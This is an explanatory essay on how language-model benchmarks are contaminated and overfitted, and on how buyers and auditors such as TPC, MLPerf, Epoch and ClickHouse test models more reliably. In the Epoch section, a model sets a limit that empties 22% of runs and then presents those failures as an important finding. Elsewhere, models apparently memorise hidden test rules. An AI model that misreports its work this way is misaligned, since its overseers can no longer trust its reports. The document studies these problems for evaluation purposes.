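GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, has been online since 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) describes GSM1k, a new version that Zhang, Da and colleagues produced for the data company Scale AI. People wrote the problems without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. The team kept 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts.

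The team matched the difficulty of the new test to the old one more carefully than the ImageNet researchers had been able to. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models still lost up to 8 points on the new problems. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Unequal drops like these change the models' ranking, as with model A in the example. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard turned out to be substantially weaker than you would expect from their scores.

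A model with an inflated score could still be capable. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but solved more than half of them, about as many as a model over 25 times its size.

Leaked questions explain only part of the overfitting. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K tended to lose more points on the fresh questions, but the correlation was modest (0.36). The Llemma models showed almost no overfitting, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. One of the most overfitted models showed little sign of having memorised the test. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers had trained on very similar problems, or had released whichever version scored best on GSM8K.

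### Leaked questions in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can seldom check directly whether test questions leaked into the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues point out in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2025) that most developers don't publish how much of a test was in that data, and that nobody else has access to it.

Researchers can get around this by contaminating a model themselves. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) trained a small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, on test items from HELM Lite, a collection of ten tests. The model got strong leaderboard scores but had no meaningful ability to generalise. This shows that memorisation alone can produce a good score, but not how often it does so in commercial models.

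*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for leaks in real models. It tests four Chinese base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet turned into assistants, on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out the next questions in the test, with the answers. One reproduced a spelling mistake ("examble") from the original. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model produced the whole question and its reference answer, apart from differences in capitals and spacing.

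They then recalculated every score with the leaked items marked wrong. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.2 to 68.6 on average and from first place to last, while two of the other three models lost less than 1.5 points each. This scoring rule is very harsh, because a model might have solved some of the questions even if it had not memorised them. One can also work out from the published figures how ERNIE did on the questions it did not recite.

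| Benchmark | Questions ERNIE recited | Original score | Score with recited questions marked wrong | Score on the remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

On the remaining questions ERNIE did almost as well as before, so scores of 4%, 14% and 17% greatly understate what it can do. But the figures in the last column may be too high, because only six HumanEval problems remained and the model may have seen some of the remaining questions in training without reciting them perfectly. The tests clearly leaked, but to learn how many points the leak added, someone would have to write new questions, as Scale AI did for GSM8K.

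### Altered and refreshed tests

Altering an old test takes less work than writing a new one. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions of existing benchmarks and gave them to 34 models. Scores fell, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same.

Lo and Lo did something similar for programming agents with MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 existing tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. The paper interprets these drops as a sign of overfitting. They may be, but the altered tasks could also be harder, and similar drops in two models aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

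Kimi's own output is better evidence of memorisation. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, asks for a harmony in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, the model included limits on how high and low each of the four voices may go, which appear in the hidden tests but not in the task. A model trained on music theory might guess these limits, so this case alone proves little. But an automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in the model's lists for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported the behaviour, also edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the newer model still followed the hidden rule.

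Other designers replace the questions on a schedule. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes ArxivRollBench, which builds a private test from each six months of new papers on the preprint server arXiv. A program cuts the papers into passages and turns them into questions in which a model puts shuffled text in order, fills a gap or predicts what comes next. A model trained before those six months can't have seen the papers. Newer models may have, so the organisers have to keep producing new editions.

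A more ambitious plan is to have people write questions that the current best model gets wrong, retrain the model on them, and repeat. Moritz Hardt's research group proved that progress under this plan can stall after a few rounds, according to *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

### Hardt's defence of rankings

Hardt, who devised the Ladder with Blum and worked on the Kaggle study, has become the best-known defender of benchmarks and also one of their critics. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, the test set should be locked away. Researchers instead put it online and used it thousands of times, and the field still advanced.

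Hardt's explanation is that benchmarks ranked models well even though their scores meant little outside the test. Models rank in the same order on many other sets of images as they do on ImageNet. Researchers built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

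Hardt thinks language models have weakened this defence in three ways:

- Nobody outside the developer knows what a model trained on. In the ImageNet years everyone used the same training images, so a better score meant a better method. Now it may mean more preparation for the test.
- Leaderboards combine many tasks into one ranking, so an extra entrant can change the order of the leaders, as it can under mean win rate.
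- Models are becoming too good for people to grade. Using other models as judges helps less than one might hope. When the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction saves no more than half of the human grading.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found that training a model on the kind of task a test contains distorts comparisons between models, though they do not consider it malpractice. Newer models seemed better on the multiple-choice exam MMLU than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this kind of preparation.

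Their remedy is to give every model the same extra training before the test, as in the tune-before-test proposal described earlier. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between two benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The extra training raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76, which means the share of pairs that two benchmarks ranked in the same order rose from about 76% to about 88%.

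The defence is also weaker at the top of a table than across the whole of it. The ImageNet study covered models that scored from 21% to 83%, and the ranking is hard to change when scores are spread that widely. Buyers mostly compare the leaders, whose scores are closer together. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found that neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in the test. Faulty marking can also move a model many places. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place once researchers had corrected the benchmarks.

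### Whether a fresh test measures anything useful

A new test with the same design as an old one has the same design faults. GSM1k contains the same kind of tidy word problems as GSM8K, so a model that solves them well but handles real invoices badly will do equally well on both. ArxivRollBench is about as fresh as a test can be, but few buyers need a model to put shuffled paragraphs back in order. An unchanged score on fresh questions rules out the possibility that the model had adapted to the original ones, but it doesn't show that either set of questions measures anything useful.

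Hardt's evidence partly answers this, because the ImageNet ranking held for different kinds of images as well as new ones. A ranking that survives a change of subject probably reflects something general about the models. Psychologists call agreement between tests of related qualities convergent validity. In Transformer's *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, the researchers who reviewed 445 benchmark articles recommend checking for it.

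For language models this answer is less convincing. Without extra training, two benchmarks rank about a quarter of model pairs differently. They agree more after training, but those results show what a model could do once someone had adapted it. Most customers use a model as sold, and Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing is still useful for judging a model as it stands.

In programming, results from different tests may agree even less. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites work by Shibaev and colleagues in which improving a model on one coding benchmark helped little on others. It also warns that passing a benchmark is no substitute for evidence that developers can maintain the code. METR's study of maintainers' judgements provides such evidence, which more fresh SWE-bench tasks with the same style of automatic grading would not have provided.

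## Surveys of buyers and tests on their own workloads

According to one account of the database market, a good TPC result got a product considered, and customers then decided whether to buy it by testing it on their own workloads.

### Database buyers in the 1990s

In Monash Research's *Historical significance of TPC benchmarks* (2009), an analyst recalls telling database vendors in the 1990s to improve their TPC results, because they would be at a severe competitive disadvantage until they did. The analyst advised vendors for a living and presumably had some idea why they lost sales, but we can't tell from the advice how weak results hurt them. Buyers may have refused to look at products with poor scores, or competitors may have used those scores in advertisements. Vendors faced other hurdles too. The analyst remembers marketing wars over single features and magazine tests, and an Oracle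 policy called WAR, for "Win All Reviews".

Vendors spent as though the results mattered. Around 1996, Computer Business Review reported that the computer maker Sequent spent about $6 million a year on benchmarks, and that a single publishable result could cost over $1 million. Sequent's benchmarking manager called it "a game we have to play". The analysts in the article assumed that customers used the scores to make a first selection.

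Three polls of customers, all reported in the same article, gave conflicting results. The Standish Group surveyed 367 IT executives, and most said that all benchmarks were unimportant. In a Computerworld survey, more than 70% of respondents called benchmarks useful and relevant. When the consultant Herb Edelstein asked about 3,000 people at a Sybase customer conference whether they used benchmarks, nobody raised a hand.

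A buyer who uses scores only to drop weak products could call the scores useful and still say they mattered little in the final choice. The surveys may therefore conflict less than they appear to, but this is a guess, because the article does not give the questions' wording. Standish was also hardly neutral, since three years earlier it had accused Oracle of abusing the TPC's rules, and its president told the magazine that all vendors cheat.

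There is better evidence that buyers ran their own trials. Sawyer writes in *Running a Benchmark*, a draft of the chapter "Doing Your Own Benchmark", that most customers who ran benchmarks did so to choose among vendors. A selection committee might find the public tests inadequate and design one around its own work. Sawyer, who also wrote the TPC's audit procedures, describes the costs and the likely arguments with vendors, apparently from experience. The chapter appears in the second edition of *The Benchmark Handbook* (Gray 1993) and, according to the bibliography dblp, in the first edition of 1991.

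This supports only half of the admission-test account, because Sawyer doesn't say that the committees had used TPC scores to decide which vendors to invite. A committee that thought the public tests inadequate might have ignored them from the start and picked vendors by reputation or from the companies it already dealt with.

The two halves fit together well in theory, since a score that separates strong products from weak ones is much less reliable for choosing among the finalists. But these witnesses illustrate the account more than they prove it. Purchasing records would be much stronger evidence, especially invitations to bid that set a minimum TPC score and lists of vendors excluded for missing it.

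### What AI buyers and researchers say

Ganhotra's article on coding leaderboards cites *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, for which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 chief information officers in 15 industries and interviewed more than two dozen buyers. They asked how companies budget for AI models, choose them, host them and judge their performance. They found that companies increasingly use public benchmarks such as Chatbot Arena as "an initial filter", then rely on internal tests and feedback from their own developers. One executive told them that "you still need to assess yourself".

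This is almost exactly the admission-test account, but it relies on what executives say they do. The survey doesn't show how many products they eliminated because of a low score. Even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of up to 10 points on any percentage, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how they chose their sample.

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that published the survey, invests in AI companies and wrote up the results to help founders sell to large businesses. The Decoder's report on the next year's survey notes that the firm has invested in OpenAI. That is a reason to be careful with the survey's market shares, though it is less obvious why the firm would want to exaggerate the use of benchmarks as a filter.

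Buyers also described other criteria, and a model can evidently get onto a shortlist without a leading score. Many bought the business version of ChatGPT because employees already loved it, and some chose Google's models because they were cheap or because the company already used Google's other products. One executive said that all the models now did most tasks well enough, which made price much more important.

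Researchers who use AI models have a similar range of habits. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists for 30 to 45 minutes each: five doctoral students, a master's student and two postdoctoral researchers. The interviewers asked them to describe the last time they chose a model for a project and a time when a leaderboard influenced a decision. They also asked whether the researchers trusted vote-based rankings more than fixed tests.

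Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but still used them as "weak priors", rough first guesses that later evidence can easily overturn. One participant said a ranking was "like a prior to somehow limit my search space".

This conclusion looks too strong given their own counts. Five of the eight knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the interview, and only three described using one as a filter. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from other people, and one put the share at 90%. All eight preferred leaderboards based on votes, but the interviewers had shown them a comparison of the two kinds, so for some this was probably a first impression.

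Most of this small group relied on colleagues to filter the models for them. Leaderboards may still have influenced the choice indirectly, if the colleagues who made the recommendations read them. Reviewers also expected the three who worked on language processing to include comparisons with the top-ranked models in their papers. Nobody in the other fields reported this expectation.

Sadeghi and colleagues recruited participants through one university, partly by asking participants to suggest others, and one person conducted and coded all the interviews. They do not claim that the results generalise. The interviews show that a person can distrust a ranking and still use it sensibly, but they don't show how many people do.

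### Epoch's tasks and its public index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. It also tests models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two were roughly tied on the public index. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

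Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round, held in October. Six models tried 11 tasks, including designing a graphic, writing a short research report and planning an experiment. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

A model's score is the share of rubric items that its work satisfies. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading a score of 65% to mean that a model is two-thirds of the way to automating a job, because models may be satisfying the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A manager who received that report would have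 to repeat the experiment, however many other rubric items the report satisfied.

The 17-point gap is large, but the sample is small, and the standard error of the average gap depends on how much the gap varied between tasks. If the November round had about 11 tasks, like October's, a standard deviation of 25 points would give a standard error of 25 ÷ √11, or about 7.5 points, and the 17-point gap would be a little over twice that. If the standard deviation were 40 points, the standard error would be about 12 points, and a 17-point gap could easily be luck.

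The tasks also change between rounds. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Dropping solved tasks keeps the test difficult, but the average then covers only work that is still hard for models. A buyer who wants to know how much of a job a model could take over would need to keep the solved tasks.

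An index can hide such differences because it averages over strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee separated the index by subject for the previous versions of these models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 against Fable's 167. A company that needs a model for programming should therefore read the near-tie differently from one that needs it for mathematics.

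Other tests of realistic work rank the models differently from Epoch. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, though it called the model bad at software engineering, and described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. Epoch and GDPx could both be right about their own tasks, but a company with different work could not safely rely on either result.

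### ClickHouse's 201 questions

ClickHouse, a database company, has an internal assistant that answers employees' plain-English questions about the business by searching the company's data warehouse. *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) describes how the company turned these questions into a test and ran 28 models on it.

Some of the questions need only one table, but harder ones need several. To find out how many support cases a customer has opened, for example, a model might have to find the customer's organisation, match it to an account in the sales records, and then look up that account's cases. The warehouse in the test has 18 tables with 865 columns, and the model must identify which ones to use.

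Real questions contain customers' names and bills, so ClickHouse built an artificial data warehouse with the same structure as the real one. The company replaced the names consistently, scaled the bill amounts, and hid every organisation that a question mentioned among many invented ones. It started with 501 candidate questions and kept 243, discarding those that made no sense on their own or could not be answered from the artificial warehouse.

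ClickHouse had no answer key, so it gave each question to three models from different developers: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If at least two reached the same result, ClickHouse treated it as correct. It dropped 39 questions on which all three disagreed and three more for legal reasons, leaving 201.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Cost of the full run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76.6% | $52 |
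| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 75% | less than $13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.7% | $1 |

The top eleven models were all their developers' most capable, so a buyer who first filtered by general reputation would have kept the best performers. The same filter would have removed DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 11 points lower at about a fiftieth of the price. It might be the best product in the table for a company whose staff check every figure anyway, but an admission test based only on accuracy can exclude it before anyone looks at the price.

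The test also revealed differences that a general score would not show. The better models found the sales tables on 87% to 98% of the questions that needed them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found them on only 55%. Gemini 3.5 Flash found them every time but scored 7 points lower on those questions than on the rest. ClickHouse can use these results to make its tables easier to find and understand, whichever model it buys.

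The company sells none of the 28 models, so it has no obvious reason to favour one. However, it sells a database that includes this kind of assistant, and it benefits if readers adopt its testing software.

### How small a difference 201 questions can detect

Suppose ClickHouse had given each model its own random set of 201 questions. The standard error of the difference between two scores, p₁ and p₂, would be

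standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ 201 + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ 201].

For Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, p₁ is 0.766 and p₂ is 0.657, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. The gap between them is 11 points, about 2.4 times the standard error, so luck alone would seldom produce it. A buyer can learn almost nothing from the 2-point gap between Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is less than half a standard error.

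ClickHouse gave every model the same questions. This makes the comparison more precise than separate sets would, because no model can get a harder set by chance.

To use this, a tester ignores the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Let b be the number that only the first model got right, c the number that only the second got right, and n the number of questions. Then

difference = (b − c) ÷ n

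standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n] ÷ n.

Fable 5.1 got 154 questions right and V4 Flash got 132, so b − c is 22. The standard error depends on b + c, the number of questions that exactly one of the two models got right.

| Questions that only one of the two got right | Standard error of the 11-point gap |
|---|---|
| 84 (about what unrelated results would give) | 4.5 points |
| 60 | 3.8 points |
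| 40 | 3.1 points |
| 30 | 2.6 points |

If the number was 40, pairing the questions helps as much as doubling the size of two separate samples. It takes no extra testing, but the tester has to keep the result for every question, because b and c can't be worked out from the two totals alone.

Comparing the top two models question by question would still not show which is better. Fable 5.1 beat V4 Pro by four questions. Suppose there were 30 questions that only one of them got right, 17 for Fable and 13 for V4 Pro. Thirty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly more than half the time. At the same rate of disagreement, ClickHouse would need about 1,500 questions before a 2-point gap was twice its standard error. It might reasonably skip the larger test and choose the model that costs less than a quarter as much.

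These figures are somewhat optimistic. They are calculated as if the questions were independent, but employees in the same team probably ask similar ones. They also leave out variation between runs of the same model and errors in the answer key. Those errors can consistently favour one model, no matter how many questions there are.

### How to build an own-workload test

The advice for databases and AI is similar enough to combine. Most of the steps below come from *Benchmark Deception* (Sawyer, Brown and Ebel, 2021), a guide for buyers of data warehouses. The example is a company that wants a model to check its invoices.

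1. Decide what choice the test should settle. If the company would pay double for five points more accuracy but not for two, the test has to be large enough to tell these apart.
2. Profile the existing work. The company might find that 70% of its invoices are routine, 20% involve a refund and 10% are in a foreign currency.
3. Choose a sample in those proportions. If the rare foreign invoices cause the most expensive mistakes, include more of them and reduce their weight in the average. Ask staff about tasks they have given up on as well, because past records won't contain those.
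4. Copy the data and replace confidential details without changing how the records relate to one another.
5. Write the correct answers and the marking rules before anyone has seen a model's output.
6. Give every product the same instructions, tools and spending limit, and tell vendors in advance what help they may give.
7. Run each product several times, and record the cost and speed as well as the accuracy. Sawyer recommends the time within which 90% of jobs finish, because two systems with the same average can have very different delays at the slow end.
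8. Keep some invoices out of sight until the end. A team that adjusts its instructions again and again on the same 200 may overfit to them.

The second and third steps take judgement, because a test that copied everything would be too expensive to run. Sawyer gives an example with four kinds of database transaction, which arrive at 6, 12, 4 and 1 per second. The second and third kinds only read records, in much the same pattern, so Sawyer merges them into one kind that arrives 16 times a second. Sawyer also merges the rare fourth kind into the first, which then arrives 7 times a second. Redirecting one set of reads then removes a table from the test. Vendors have two kinds of transaction to program instead of four, and the database still handles 23 transactions a second and does roughly the same work.

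Each such shortcut makes the test a little less like the actual work. Rare tasks can add up to a large share of that work. Sawyer describes a system in which 500 uncommon transaction types make up 20% of it. A fast system keeps the programs for common transactions in memory but has to fetch the uncommon ones from disk, so leaving them out of the test would overstate the performance of every product, and of some more than others.

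RDEL's *How well do public benchmarks predict AI coding agent performance in production?* summarises a test made from 132 requests that programmers had typed to AI models at work. The requests used internal vocabulary, referred to earlier changes by name and assumed knowledge of the company. Nearly half concerned code in the language Hack, and 18.9% concerned Python, the only language in SWE-bench. Rewriting these requests as clear, self-contained tasks would remove much of what made them difficult.

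### Cost

Sawyer warns buyers that they "will always spend more than you think" on a test and learn less than they hoped. Tests require programmers to prepare the data and managers to settle disputes between vendors, and they delay the new system. Ebel is more optimistic, saying that a fair test takes only a couple of weeks to prepare, but Ebel trained people to run such tests for Teradata, a data-warehouse company, and had a reason to make them sound easy.

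Running a test on an AI model can be very cheap. ClickHouse's most expensive reported run cost less than dinner for two, though collecting the questions, building the warehouse and checking the marking would have cost far more in staff time. Tests on long programming tasks can be much more expensive. Zencoder, which sells AI programming tools, reports spending about $50,000 on one batch of private and public tests, including retries and failed runs.

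Some people doubted that buyers' own tests were worth the money. Edelstein told Computer Business Review that the major databases did not differ dramatically in performance, so a customer would often gain little for the cost of a trial. An AI buyer could say the same about the leading models. The argument works if the buyer is comparing only speed or accuracy, but it is weaker when two products of similar quality differ in price by a factor of four.

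### Badly chosen tasks

Ebel describes a vendor who asks a customer for its five worst queries and promises to run them far faster than the current system. The vendor may well succeed, but in Ebel's experience, 60% to 90% of the queries in a data warehouse finish in under a second, and the very slow ones might be a thousandth of the total. A system that ran the slow queries faster and everything else slower would do well on the vendor's test but frustrate nearly all its users.

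Customers can make the same kind of mistake in their own tests. An administrator at an American insurance company tested products by submitting 500 simple queries at once, and then 1,000. The winning product was faster because it spent less effort planning each query, but complicated queries can take far longer without a good plan. Six months after the company bought the product, the system kept crashing under its normal workload.

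A large mortgage company chose eight demanding queries that together used 402,813 seconds of processor time and returned an average of 199 million rows each. Storing so many rows would have filled the disk of the computer running the test, so the testers changed the queries to return only the number of rows. The database could count the rows without producing them, and the processor time fell to 15 seconds, a drop of more than 99.99%. The company was about to compare three vendors using the changed queries.

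Ebel names neither company, so nobody can check these stories. Teradata's products are meant for large, mixed workloads, so Teradata would expect to do well on the test Ebel recommends, which has many users and simultaneous data updates. Ebel says no salesperson recommends a test they expect to lose, and this applies to Ebel's recommendation too. The mistakes are still easy to recognise, and a buyer can avoid them by checking that the test resembles an ordinary day's work.

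### Help from vendors

Vendors can't train on the questions in a private test, but they can influence the test in person. Jaffray (2024), in *Benchmarks That Aren't Your Friends*, retells a story about a customer who was trying out a database with YCSB, a public testing program with adjustable settings. The customer had chosen a setting that sends most requests to a few records, as happens with popular products in a shop. With many users competing for the same records, the database was slow.

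The vendor's sales engineer told the customer that the test was set up wrongly and changed it to spread requests evenly over all the records. This removed the competition for popular records, performance improved, and the customer bought the product. If the customer's real work had popular records, the customer chose the product using a test that left out the main difficulty.

Jaffray heard this story second-hand and names nobody, so it only illustrates how such a thing can happen. Jaffray also argues that people who cheat on an internal benchmark cheat only themselves. That is true if the buyer runs the test alone, but in this story the engineer made the change and the customer suffered for it.

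Vendors can also compete by sending better staff, which Sawyer calls the "war of wizards". The losing vendor complains that the winner used better experts and asks to rerun the test with its own. The new loser then does the same, and the test becomes a contest between specialists who will leave after the sale. Sawyer's solution is to announce one trial with no reruns. If one team finds an improvement that would work on every product, the buyer should either forbid it or share it with the other teams.

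A good product can fail a strict single trial because of a simple setup mistake. A buyer could reduce this risk by allowing a practice run on different data first. AI buyers have the same problem when a vendor's engineers write the instructions for their own model and the buyer's staff write them for the others.

### Biased graders

To decide which answers were right, ClickHouse took the majority vote of a panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. When a model from one of these developers was under test, a different model from the same developer served on the panel. Brown compared each judge's votes on answers from its own developer's models with the other two judges' votes on the same answers. After adjusting for some judges being more lenient with everyone, Brown found favouritism of at most 1.2 points.

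This check is useful, but it can't detect an error that all the judges share. The greater risk is that two of the three committee models may have made the same mistake, which would put a wrong answer in the answer key. A better model would then lose the point for answering correctly. Brown acknowledges that ClickHouse does not know how often this happened, and hopes to have people check every answer in future.

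In the published figures, all three committee models agreed on 51.7% of the final questions and two of the three agreed on the rest, so their original answers matched the key on 84% of questions on average. Yet no model scored above 76.6% on the test, which at least two of the three also took. Either models often give different answers when they try a question again, or the judges marked more strictly than the committee did. A company that ran each model only once could not tell which explanation was right.

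Dropping the questions on which all three committee models disagreed probably removed many of the hardest ones. Those might have separated the leading models best, and a person who knew the data might have been able to answer them.

Human graders have their own preferences. Sawyer noticed that a selection team tends to examine the product it knows best very severely and accept other vendors' claims at face value. *Stop chasing AI benchmarks* (Candelon, Evgeniou and colleagues, 2025) recommends that experts or future users review a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. Two of its four authors worked for Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on such projects, and the article discloses that some of the businesses it mentions are clients of their employers.

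Human review can also find faults outside the model. Candelon and colleagues describe a company that tested a chatbot for answering employees' questions about personnel matters. The reviewers traced many of the wrong answers to faulty updates in the company's records, so a different model would have repeated those errors.

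## Which TPC rules carry over to AI benchmarks

In *From Benchmarketing to Benchmaxxing* (2026), Kostas Pardalis argues that AI companies are repeating the database industry's benchmark wars on a larger scale. He co-founded Typedef, which makes AI agents for data engineers. He advises buyers to build their own tests, as Typedef did, mainly because no public benchmark can represent one company's work. A model might help the computer scientist Donald Knuth with a proof but be unable to handle a data pipeline that breaks because someone changed the currency of a column in the sales records.

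Typedef sells to the kind of buyer it advises, and a small company has little to gain from the big leaderboards, but Epoch's and ClickHouse's results support its advice. However, a private test helps only the company that runs it, and a buyer with forty candidates still needs a public score to shorten the list. The TPC made public database scores more trustworthy by changing the rules for publishing them, and some of those rules could work for AI benchmarks.

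The Linked Data Benchmark Council (LDBC), founded in 2013, modelled its benchmarks on the TPC's but tests graph databases, which store networks such as friendships. *Database benchmarks* (Szárnyas, 2026), by Gábor Szárnyas, who was a board member of the council, reports that the top speed on one LDBC test rose about thirtyfold in five years. People also told the council that they had seen companies' requests for proposals that demanded official LDBC results. This evidence about purchasing is second-hand and comes from a smaller market, but similar evidence is missing for the TPC in the 1990s.

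An LDBC audit usually takes three or four months, and the council runs on about €150,000 a year. Several members want it to do less benchmarking. Meanwhile, database vendors have moved towards simple, unaudited leaderboards. The best known, ClickBench, has results for more than 75 systems, and a fast system finishes the test in under 20 minutes. ClickHouse designed and maintains ClickBench, and also competes on it.

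### MLPerf

The AI benchmark closest to the TPC's is MLPerf, which measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. MLCommons, a consortium with over 125 members, runs it. In MLPerf's Closed division, every entrant in a test runs the same model, so a buyer can use the scores to compare machines but not to find out which model gives the best answers.

Jiang (2022), in *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, describes how an audit works:

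1. The auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement, connects to the vendor's system, and checks that the hardware and software match the submission.
2. The auditor picks some of the tests and has the vendor run them again. By convention, a difference of more than 2% from the submitted result counts as material.
3. To find out whether the system has stored the answers, the auditor may ask the vendor to damage the model slightly, for instance by removing a layer. The answers should get much worse while the speed stays about the same. If the answers stay good, the system is probably looking them up.
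4. The vendor has to explain how its optimisations would work on models outside the benchmark.

Szárnyas explains that auditors for the TPC's decision-support benchmark, TPC-H, similarly replace the table and column names in a query with random characters, so that a database can't recognise the query by its names and switch to a plan that engineers wrote for it in advance.

MLPerf also has advertising rules. Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, a company may publish a result that MLCommons has not reviewed, but it must put the word "unverified" next to the score. It may not compare an MLPerf result with a result from another test. Anyone can report a violation, and the company then has three business days to take the material down. MLCommons may criticise the company publicly, refuse its future submissions, or permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

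The main omission is price. The Next Platform's *We Need A Proper AI Inference Benchmark Test* argues that the testing of AI inference (running finished models) is still in its DebitCredit phase, because MLPerf doesn't list the price of any machine. MLPerf has an official method for measuring power, but vendors can submit results without using it, so the article is not quite right that MLPerf has no figures for power consumption.

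In March, MLCommons (2026) announced MLPerf Endpoints, which can test any hosted model through its web address. It plots each user's speed against total output and shows only combinations that the vendor has achieved. Vendors will be able to submit audited results at any time, whereas MLPerf used to publish results twice a year. MLCommons says it took the idea from the TPC and from SPEC, an industry group that publishes processor benchmarks.

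### The rules one by one

The rules are looser for scores that compare the models themselves. Artificial Analysis probably does the most to standardise these scores. Its *AI Model Evaluations* lists nine tests in the current version of the firm's Intelligence Index. The firm runs the tests itself and publishes their weights, how many times it repeats each one, and which ones are private.

| TPC rule | Nearest AI practice in 2026 | What is missing when buyers compare models |
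|---|---|---|
| Functional specification: any product may enter if it does the defined job | Most tests accept any model | A common harness, with the same tools and number of attempts |
| Published price | Artificial Analysis collects developers' prices, and some testers report the cost of a run | A cost beside every launch score, and the cost of wrong answers |
| Full disclosure report | Published methods and, for some tests, code | Training data, rejected variants and the result of each task |
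| Audit before publication | MLPerf's peer review and audits | An outside check of the scores that developers measure themselves |
| Ban on benchmark specials | MLPerf bans systems that detect the benchmark | A way to tell training for the test from training for the work |
| Challenges | MLCommons accepts complaints from anyone | A body that can withdraw a model's score |
| Fair use | "Verified" and "unverified" labels on MLPerf results | Similar labels in model announcements |
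| Retirement | Artificial Analysis drops saturated tests from its index | A rule about quoting tests after they retire |

Price is the easiest of these to add, but the TPC's formula needs a change. The TPC divides a system's price by its speed, and a database that returns wrong answers fails the audit. Every AI model gets some answers wrong. On ClickHouse's 201-question test, Claude Fable 5.1 cost $52 and got 47 questions wrong, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $1 and got 69 wrong. Fable cost 34 cents per correct answer, and DeepSeek cost less than a cent. But if each wrong answer costs the company more than about $2.32 in staff time or bad decisions, Fable is cheaper overall, because its extra $51 prevents 22 wrong answers. A buyer therefore needs the price and the number of errors separately, and has to estimate what each error would cost.

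AI prices are simpler in one respect, because developers of hosted models usually charge by the token, a short piece of text. The TPC's pricing rules, by contrast, assume that a customer hires all the hardware for three years. Szárnyas points out that this assumption brought the price of Databricks's 256 machines to $5.2 million, which no sensible customer would pay to process 100 terabytes when cloud machines can be rented by the hour.

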